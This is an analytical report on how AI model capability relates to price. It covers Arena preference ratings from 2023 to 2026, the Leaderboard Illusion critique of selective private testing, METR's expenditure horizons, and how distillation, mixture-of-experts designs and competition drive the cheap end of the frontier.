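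METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speed gain of only about 1.2%, so even the best agents still level off early on this task and cost more than people beyond that point. Experiments on rented chips accounted for 70% to 90% of most bills, partly because METR's harness was inefficient, so cheaper tokens alone would have saved at most about 30%.

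## Arena preference ratings against model price

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, without an answer key. Its ratings go back to spring 2023, making them one of the longest series available to compare with prices. The best rating available has risen every year at low, middle and high prices. At middle and high prices, it rose much more slowly in 2026 than in the two years before, probably in part because voters find it harder to choose between two good answers.

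### From votes to ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. It began as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. By 22 November 2026, Text Arena, its board for everyday chat, had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

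Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings R:

**P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))**

If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.56 = 64% of the time. With a 20-point lead, A should win 53% of the time. Rating differences are therefore proportional to the log odds of winning, with every 174 points adding 1 to the log odds. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

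As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, only the gaps between ratings matter. Arena fixes one model's rating and measures the others against it (Arena, 2025). In its July 2025 charts, that model was Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. A March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, Cherry AI's *モデルランキング* (2026), lists Mixtral at 1196. Most of that difference presumably comes from a change of scale, so ratings published in different years can't go on one chart without checking that their scales match.

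### Charts of rating against price

Arena publishes its own frontier charts, and the older kind has a blended token price on the horizontal axis. Arena labels the blend "3:1", and its figures work out to three output tokens for every input token, the reverse of Artificial Analysis' ratio. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so its blended price is $40 per million tokens on Arena's chart and would be $20 with Artificial Analysis' ratio.

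On Arena's price list from about September 2026, the Pareto frontier ran from Mistral Small, at 7 cents and a rating of 1274, to Fable 5, at $40 and a rating of 1506. GLM-5.3-Flash was rated 1475 at 21 cents. Fable 5 cost about 190 times as much per token as GLM-5.3-Flash and, with a 31-point lead, would win about 54% of votes against it.

Arena now also plots the median cost per task. In November the record holder, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1527 at 5 cents a task. The chart can't be used to trace changes over time, because Arena lacks cost data for 315 of the 427 models, including most of those from before 2026. On its separate board for agents, Arena lets readers switch between the 25th, 50th and 95th percentile of cost. Independent charts measure cost differently; paraplouis, for example, uses only the input price, which makes models with expensive output look cheaper than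 they are.

A cheap model with a high rating makes good launch publicity. In March 2024, Arena announced that Anthropic's new Claude 3 Haiku had reached "GPT-4 level", as Tom's Guide reported in *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. That claim is still fairly accurate. In the March 2026 table, Haiku is 26 points below the original GPT-4 and 14 below GPT-4's June 2023 version, and its price is about a fiftieth of theirs.

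Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. According to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the version that beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta released. The released version is rated 1327, below Gemini 2.0 Flash (1360) and every GPT-4o version in the table.

### The frontier from 2023 to 2026

Cherry AI's March 2026 copy of the Arena leaderboard rates models from all four years on one scale and lists their token prices. The table uses the models' release dates to show the best rating available at each date under three caps on Arena's blended price. The last column uses Arena's November leaderboard, except that the price for GLM-5.3-Flash is from September. Brackets show the gain since the previous date.

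| Price per million tokens | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.25 | About 1000 to 1150 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1309 (+159 to 309) | MiMo-V2-Flash, 1392 (+83) | GLM-5.3-Flash, 1476 (+84) |
| Up to $4 | Gemini Pro, 1234 | DeepSeek V3, 1358 (+124) | Gemini 3 Flash, 1474 (+116) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1498 (+24) |
| Up to $50 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1312 | o1, 1402 (+90) | Gemini 3 Pro, 1486 (+84) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 (+41) |

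The first cell is a range because the table has no prices for the weakest models of 2023. A May 2026 thread by Arena, reposted in traeai's *5 patterns in Text Arena's price–performance Pareto frontier since 2023*, gives a rating of about 1000 for the best model under 20 cents in 2023. But an earlier copy of Arena's leaderboard, Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), lists the December 2023 version of Mistral 7B at 1150, and hosts probably charged about 20 cents for such a small model.

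Scores from March and November are comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking went from 1500 to 1496 over those months, and five cheap open-weight models changed by at most one point between the March and September lists. The record score is less precise, as LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a 95% interval of 1518 to 1537 in late October, from only 4,403 votes. Even a score of 1537 would leave the 2026 gain well short of the 84 points gained in 2025.

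Ratings rose the most at the cheap end, as Arena also concluded in its thread. Since the end of 2024, the gain there has been 167 points, modestly more than the 140 at the middle price and 125 at the top. At $4 and $50, the gains were almost the same in 2024 and 2025, then less than half as large over the following 11 months or so.

The steady pace in the cheapest row depends on DeepSeek V3's price and on where the price cap is set, so it is not evidence that gains are speeding up or slowing down. The table prices V3 at $3.71, but DeepSeek's promotional price at launch was just under 25 cents. Counting V3 as a cheap model would make the last two gains 34 and 84 points, an apparent speed-up. Raising the cap from 25 to 50 cents would instead make gains appear to slow. At the table's prices, Llama 3.3 would lead with 1318 at the end of 2024 and Grok 4.1 with 1471 a year later, which leaves a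 gain of about 5 points for 2026. The table lists Grok 4.1 at the price of xAI's fast version, which may be a mistake.

The models that set rating records have also become cheaper per token. At Arena's blended price per million tokens, GPT-4 Turbo cost $25 and o1 cost $49, but Gemini 3 Pro cost $9.50 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest rating on the board, costs $8.

The price of reaching a given score also fell fastest in the early years. According to Arena, the price of GPT-4-level quality fell about 500-fold, from roughly $50 in 2023 to 10 cents in May 2026. Most of that drop came in the first eighteen months. By autumn 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had passed the original GPT-4's score of 1286 at a price of 24 cents. In Arena's list two years later, the cheapest model to match GPT-4 cost 9 cents.

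The price of matching o1's Arena rating fell about 115-fold in the nine months to September 2025, when Grok 4 Fast reached it. The price of matching Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1486 fell only about threefold in the ten months after its release. The second drop is that small only because GLM-5.3-Flash, at a forty-fifth of Gemini 3 Pro's price, fell 11 points short. Voters would still choose it over Gemini 3 Pro about 48% of the time.

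### Why the gains may have shrunk

A rating has no upper limit, so it can't saturate the way a percentage score does, but voters can stop noticing differences between models. About a third of prompts in Arena's 2025 data were hard. Suppose a new model wins 75% of votes against its predecessor on those prompts and ties on the rest. It wins 58% overall, which gives it a lead of 58 rating points, compared with 191 on the hard prompts alone.

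Some of Arena's prompt categories separate models more sharply than its full set of prompts does. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports this for Expert, a category containing 5.5% of all prompts. Coding prompts also separate models more sharply. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash trailed the leading Claude Opus model by 30 points over all prompts. In May, it trailed a newer Opus by 54 points on coding prompts (Arena, 2026), though the two Opus models have about the same overall rating.

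The mix of prompts and voters changes too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through, which brought in longer and harder prompts. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. It added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to remove both effects.

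A retired model is harder to compare because voters never see it matched against newer ones. Arena lost the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when OpenAI updated its service that June. The older version then rated higher than its replacement. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, offered three possible reasons in *Chatbot Arena* (2023): the voters had changed, the old version had not been matched against the newer models, or people preferred it. LMSYS put the old version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and its win rates held up. The two versions are 12 points apart in the March 2026 table.

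The very start of the series is also misleading, because the first board did not include GPT-4, which was already on sale. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added it. When Arena released the board's full history, it noted that the average of the top five had risen from a little over 1000 in May 2023 to nearly 1500. Measured from GPT-4's 1286, the record score has risen by about 240 points, roughly half as much.

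### Long answers and style control

Voters may favour an answer for being long or neatly laid out, and a blended token price ignores length. Style control tries to remove the effect on the rating. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the fit:

**log odds that A wins = (R_A − R_B) ÷ 174 + (length effect × length difference) + (formatting effects × formatting differences)**

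Arena's style-controlled fit estimates model ratings and style effects together. If a model wins 64% of votes against another, it leads by about 100 points, but if its extra length accounts for 40 of those points, its controlled lead is 60. Arena publishes ratings with and without style control and now shows the controlled ratings by default. It has also studied a control for sentiment, since newer models had begun to sound more emotionally expressive.

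Style control can remove some of the credit a model earns for answers that are longer because they contain more useful content. It also does not adjust for cost. On the November board, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and Claude Fable 5 at high effort had the same token price of $40 and ratings of 1502 and 1504, but the median task cost 46 cents with the first and 14 cents with the second.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

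The best-known criticism of the board is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere. Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by the time the paper appeared, investors were using these ratings to judge billions of dollars of investment. The researchers objected that some large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They found 27 such versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company could use that data to train models to please Arena's voters.

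Arena replied that its policy on pre-release testing was public, that the testing helped its users, and that it published ratings only for models that companies released. It also disputed the paper's account of how open models fared. Private testing was common. In April 2025, Arena (2025) counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

The size of the possible bias depends on which votes count. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each score has a 95% interval of 10 points either way, which is typical for about 3,500 votes. The highest-scoring version will appear about 10 points too good. If fresh votes after release replace the old ones, they remove that error, and Arena's reply is a fair answer to this part of the complaint. It doesn't answer the other part, because if the versions really differ, a company can choose the one that voters like most, and its advantage lasts.

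Arena has since changed its method in ways that address some of the complaints. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to models that appear in very many votes. That September it started marking ratings as "preliminary" for models that had been on the site anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in. A 10-point error would barely affect the yearly gains of 2024, but it would be a large part of the 24 points gained at the middle price in 2026.

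### Where voters disagree with scored tests

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an expensive model rated below a much cheaper one on Arena. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its Intelligence Index, and OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Ten weeks after Arena added it on 11 September, it was outside the top 15, so its rating was below 1493. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs less than a tenth as much per token, was rated 1498.

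Other OpenAI models fit the pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index, but in October its Arena rating was 1480 and the older model's was 1485, a difference well within the noise. GPT-5.2, which sharply raised the ARC-AGI-2 score available for $2, has a lower Arena rating than GPT-5.1 when both run at high effort. GPT-5 at high effort is rated 9 points below the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in March 2025.

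These reversals make sense if most everyday prompts don't need the extra ability, or if voters can't check the answers that do. Either reason could also help explain why Arena's gains at middle and high prices shrank in the same year that SWE-bench Verified scores rose faster, though that test's faults may explain part of the rise.

Arena ratings and benchmark scores differ most for cheap models. The cheapest row of ratings shows no jump comparable to the 2026 jump in SWE-bench scores at 5 cents a task. Yet the ratings make cheap models look closer to the best than they are on long technical tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash is rated 51 points below the record, which means voters would still choose it over the top model 43% of the time. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Luna solved only about a ninth as many tasks as Claude Opus 5.

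Arena publishes its past ratings by category, so researchers could repeat the price table for coding or Expert prompts alone. If the slowdown disappeared in those categories, easy prompts would be the likely cause. If it remained, even users with difficult questions would not be benefiting from the progress on scored tests.

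## Small, distilled and mixture-of-experts models at the cheap end

Small models have improved mainly because developers train them better and use designs that need less computing per token. These technical gains lower the cost of producing an answer. Competition between sellers also lowers prices, partly by shrinking margins. Open-weight models gave the best value at many low budgets until the summer of 2026, but by the end of October closed models gave the best value at almost all of those budgets.

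### What makes a cheap model good

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher can write out worked solutions to as many problems as the developer can afford. It can also supply its probability for every possible next token, and the student then learns to match those probabilities by minimising:

**loss = −Σ P_teacher(token) × ln P_student(token)**

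The sum is over every token in the model's vocabulary. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30%, the student learns that the second was also a reasonable choice, which ordinary text would not show. The developer pays for the teacher's output once, during training, so the buyer pays only to run the student.

In *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), the software company Village says distillation may favour companies with closed models. These companies can distil their own best models, while their terms of use generally forbid competitors to train on the outputs. For example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. That timing fits the explanation, but Village did not test it.

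A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, the July 2026 version of DeepSeek's small open-weight model, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them (4.6%) for each token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

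- A dense model of the same size would need 2 × 284 billion = 568 billion operations.
- V4 Flash needs 2 × 13 billion = 26 billion, about 22 times fewer.

The memory requirement doesn't fall, because the next token may need any of the experts. Willison (2026) lists the download at 167 GB, slightly more than two 80 GB chips can hold. A host can spread the cost of that memory over many users by running their requests together, so the design saves much more for a busy service than for someone running the model alone. The download also includes a small draft module, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains. The module speeds up text generation by proposing several tokens for the main model to check at once.

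Shorter reasoning saves money too. Willison notes that when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in September 2025, the new version used half as many output tokens on Artificial Analysis' index. But the cheapest models sometimes use more tokens than larger ones. In April 2026 the first V4 Flash used 240 million output tokens on the index, compared with 190 million for the larger V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At 28 cents per million, those 240 million tokens cost about $67, and the whole run cost $113, compared with $4,811 for Claude Opus 4.7.

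Reducing reasoning effort can also lower the score, especially on harder tasks. ARC Prize lists V4 Flash 0731 at 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 with maximum effort and 84.0% with low effort. On ARC-AGI-2, the same change lowers its score from 61.4% to 46.0%.

### Better technology or thinner margins

The July update to V4 Flash is an unusually clear example of a technical gain. It raised the model's index score from 40 to 50 in three months, with the same architecture, size and token prices. It also used 12% fewer output tokens, so the improvement must have come from training. The improvement was largest on agent work. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose 17 points to 79%, while the GPQA Diamond score rose one point to 91%.

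This version cost about 2.8 cents a task and had the best score available at that price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* mistakenly describes the average cost of one task, roughly 3 cents, as the cost of the full benchmark suite.

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, without changing the model, on the day DeepSeek released the update. Two weeks earlier, Luna had scored 51 at a cost of 21 cents a task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). An 80% cut would bring that to about 4 cents, but Artificial Analysis put V4 Flash's cost about 60% below Luna's new cost, which implies that Luna now costs about 7 cents. With either figure, the cost of a score of 51 fell by at least two-thirds.

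A company can cut the price of an unchanged model without cutting its margin if it finds a cheaper way to run the model. OpenAI gave that explanation in September for GPT-6 Luna, which costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that the company credited better inference and caching. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the reduction.

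DeepSeek discounts cached input tokens by 98%, while most of the industry discounts them by 90%. Suppose an agent reads a million input tokens, 95% of them cached. At V4 Flash's prices, that costs just under 1 cent with DeepSeek's discount and about 2 cents with the usual one.

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* compares two models with nearly equal index scores. It puts DeepSeek's September model at 27 cents a task and Grok 4.5 at $1.04. Output accounts for about 11 cents of the DeepSeek bill and 16 cents of the Grok bill, so nearly all of the 77-cent gap comes from input. Grok's price for cached input is 50 times DeepSeek's.

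DeepSeek's own prices don't closely follow compute either. V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token, about a quarter more than V4 Flash, but its output price of $1.20 per million tokens is more than four times as high. It needs more memory because its total size nearly doubled to 552 billion parameters, but the price increase probably also includes a higher margin.

Open-weight models offer a way to estimate how much margins matter. Any company can host one, so competition should push its price towards the cost of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated the price trend for these models as mostly technical and compared it with the trend for closed models:

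| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price fall, all frontier models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Yearly price fall, open-weight frontier models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

"Algorithms" here includes distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data. On GPQA, the trend for all frontier models is only about 1.2 times as fast as the open-weight trend, so shrinking margins can explain little of it. On AIME it is 2.5 times as fast, so competition may have mattered more. Closed companies could also have made faster technical progress in mathematics, which would be counted as competition under this method.

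The estimate depends heavily on using only models that were on the frontier when they were released. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. The threefold gain from algorithms therefore applies to the best-value open models, not to typical ones.

Hosts can also lower prices by serving a worse version of a model, for example by storing its parameters with less precision, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Willison points to tests by Artificial Analysis in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b performed unevenly across hosts. Gundlach and colleagues paired the lowest available price with a score measured by Epoch AI. If the cheapest host served a weaker version, their chart would show a combination of price and score that no buyer could get.

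### Who holds the cheap end

In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the low- and middle-cost parts of the GPQA Diamond frontier in Gundlach and colleagues' data, while closed models made up most of the top. Among the open-weight models, dense models were the best value only at the lowest costs, and their scores levelled off at around 60%. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier above that.

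The researchers suggest that an expert may need a certain minimum size to be useful, so dividing a small model into experts could do more harm than good. Choosing experts and moving data between them also adds work, which makes up a larger share of a small model's running cost. They think distillation and mixture-of-experts designs might help explain why the price of reaching high GPQA scores fell faster than the price of reaching low ones.

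They also warn that the comparison doesn't show that the design caused the better scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so they may have had better data and training methods. The gap could have been much smaller if developers had trained new dense models with the same methods.

Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from August 2026, gives some support to that warning. It appears to be dense, yet it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to Willison. That was two points above V4 Flash's July score, with less than a tenth of the total parameters. It needs about twice as much arithmetic per token as V4 Flash, so it isn't necessarily cheaper to serve, but it is far easier to fit on one chip.

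Open-weight models' hold on the cheap end has been much less stable than one snapshot suggests. Village took 201 budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task, and found the most capable model at each one. The table shows the share of budgets at which that model was open-weight:

| | End of March | End of June | End of September | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
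| 2024 | 6% | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| 2025 | 7% | 7% | 52% | 30% |
| 2026 | 26% | 41% | 20% | 3% (31 October) |

The November 2025 GPQA snapshot came soon after this series peaked. The peak came largely from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was the best choice at nearly half of all budgets in its launch week. In June 2026, the first V4 Flash alone was the best choice at nearly a third of budgets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, along with Claude Haiku 5.5, then became the best choices across most of this range. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models accounted for 11 of the 21 points on the October frontier.

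Village's figures come from statistical estimates of both ability and cost, so the exact shares are uncertain, and they also depend on the range of budgets. With budgets from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times its cost, the open-weight share in October rises from 3% to 16%, because tiny open models are still the best option at the lowest budgets.

Artificial Analysis' frontier changed in a similar way. When the company introduced version 4.3 of its index in September, it reported that four companies were on the frontier and that OpenAI held most of it. By November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on the frontier. But three of the five models on Vals AI's final SWE-bench Verified frontier, also from September, were open-weight, so the best cheap model still depends on the task.

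### A fixed price for teaching knowledge

One benchmark outside mathematics and programming has a published series at a fixed low price. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, took questions from Chilean teachers' exams and translated them into English. The questions ask, for example, which classroom activity would best test a given skill. The researchers scored 97 models on 899 questions with four options each, and recorded the best score available at 10 cents per million input tokens:

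| Date | Best score at $0.10 | Logit | Gain per year since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 50% | 0.00 | — |
| November 2024 | 70% | 0.85 | 1.45 logits |
| June 2025 | 82% | 1.52 | 1.15 logits |

Both intervals are seven months long, and the score rose 20 points in the first and 12 in the second. The slowdown is smaller in logits, about one standard error, so the data are also consistent with steady progress. Correcting for guesses gives rates of 1.9 and 1.3 logits a year, a larger slowdown but still within the usual margin of error.

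The cheap end nevertheless improved faster than the record over the whole period. Claude 3 Opus had the best score in April 2024, 76%, at $15 per million input tokens. In June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 89%. The record gained 0.9 logits in those 14 months, while the best score at 10 cents per million input tokens gained 1.5 logits and passed Opus's old record at 1/150 of its price.

This price does not include output tokens. That made little difference in early 2024, when models answered with a single letter, but some later models reason before answering. If a question has 600 input tokens at 10 cents per million and a model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens at 30 cents per million, the reasoning costs five times as much as the input. If the 2025 leader reasoned and the earlier ones didn't, progress at a constant total cost slowed more than the table shows.

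The series has two advantages over the price-capped GPQA results. The researchers had not published the question set before testing the models, so contamination is less likely. They also tried to use hosts that served each open-weight model at its original precision, even when another host was cheaper.

### Tiny networks trained on puzzles

Some of the cheapest points on the ARC-AGI-1 frontier come from networks that can only solve these puzzles. The best-known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% with 7 million parameters, as Vahdati and colleagues report. It stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as numbers. According to ARC Prize, it revises the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times.

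The independent researcher mvakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the 7 million figure leaves out more than 100 million parameters that store information about individual puzzles. mvakde trained a small transformer (the standard design for language models) from scratch and got almost the same score without the repeated revisions. The work took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covers both training and answering, whereas the leaderboard's cost for a language model excludes training.

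The network learned from the example grids of all the test puzzles together. When it learned each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so the method does not yet work well on harder puzzles of the same kind.

These networks matter only at the lowest budgets. Generative AI's *reasoning for a tenth of a cent* compares one of them, BDH-CQ, with GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort. Luna scored 34.2%, about five points higher than BDH-CQ, but cost 11 times as much, roughly 0.8 cents a task. For 2 cents, V4 Flash scored 89.0% and could also do other work.

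### Do cheap models do worse outside benchmarks?

Distilled models may learn to imitate good benchmark answers without gaining the ability behind them. If so, the cheap end of the frontier has improved less than the charts suggest. A direct test would compare two small models that differ only in whether they were distilled. Most public results compare cheap models with expensive ones, so they can show whether cheap models are brittle but not whether distillation is the cause.

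The clearest weakness is factual knowledge. V4 Flash 0731 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, but answered only 37% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of facts. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 84% instead of declining. The test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so the model scored 37 − (0.84 × 63), or about −16.

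The July update greatly improved V4 Flash's agent work but left its factual accuracy at 37%. Artificial Analysis notes that the unchanged accuracy is consistent with the model's unchanged size. Further training can apparently improve a small model's tool use without letting it store many more facts. GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model from OpenAI, also tends to guess, giving a wrong answer 85% of the time when it lacked the correct one.

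An overall score can hide this weakness from a buyer who needs reliable facts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 40 on version 4.3 of the index and Grok 4.5 scored 39, but on the factual test DeepSeek scored −5 and Grok scored 25.

However, cheap models often remain competitive on unfamiliar tasks. V4.1 Flash beat Grok 4.5 by 1424 to 1283 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a private test set. In 2025, Qwen 3 32B, which cost less than 10 cents per million input tokens, scored 82% on the teaching benchmark's previously unpublished questions, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and 79% for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. But Lelièvre and colleagues also found that the 15 weakest models varied much more between subjects than the 15 strongest.

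The change to harder index tests only slightly supports the idea that cheap models are brittle. DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 fell 17 points, from 53 in August to 36 on version 4.3, while Grok 4.5 fell 15 points from its July score of 54. If DeepSeek's earlier score had come mostly from familiarity with the old tests, the gap between the two losses should have been larger.

The drop in score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 doesn't separate cheap models from expensive ones much either. V4 Flash dropped by 1.6 logits. Claude Opus 4.6, which cost far more, dropped by 1.8 logits, from 93.0% to 68.8%. mvakde argues that language models' gains on both tests come mainly from training on artificial puzzles. If so, expensive models' scores are inflated too.

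Cheap models fall behind more clearly on long or very new tasks, as V4.1 Flash did on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Luna did on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and very long texts. These gaps could come from the models' size, their training or both.

Reports from users suggest that cheap models are good enough for many routine jobs. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said that open models and cheaper closed ones were helping businesses limit costs while getting as much or more out of AI. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes a project to check about ten thousand scientific papers for reused data. A full pass cost a little over $100 in August 2026, compared with several thousand dollars in March for a model with the same index score. The saving is real if the cheaper model makes no more mistakes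 on those papers, but equal index scores don't guarantee that.
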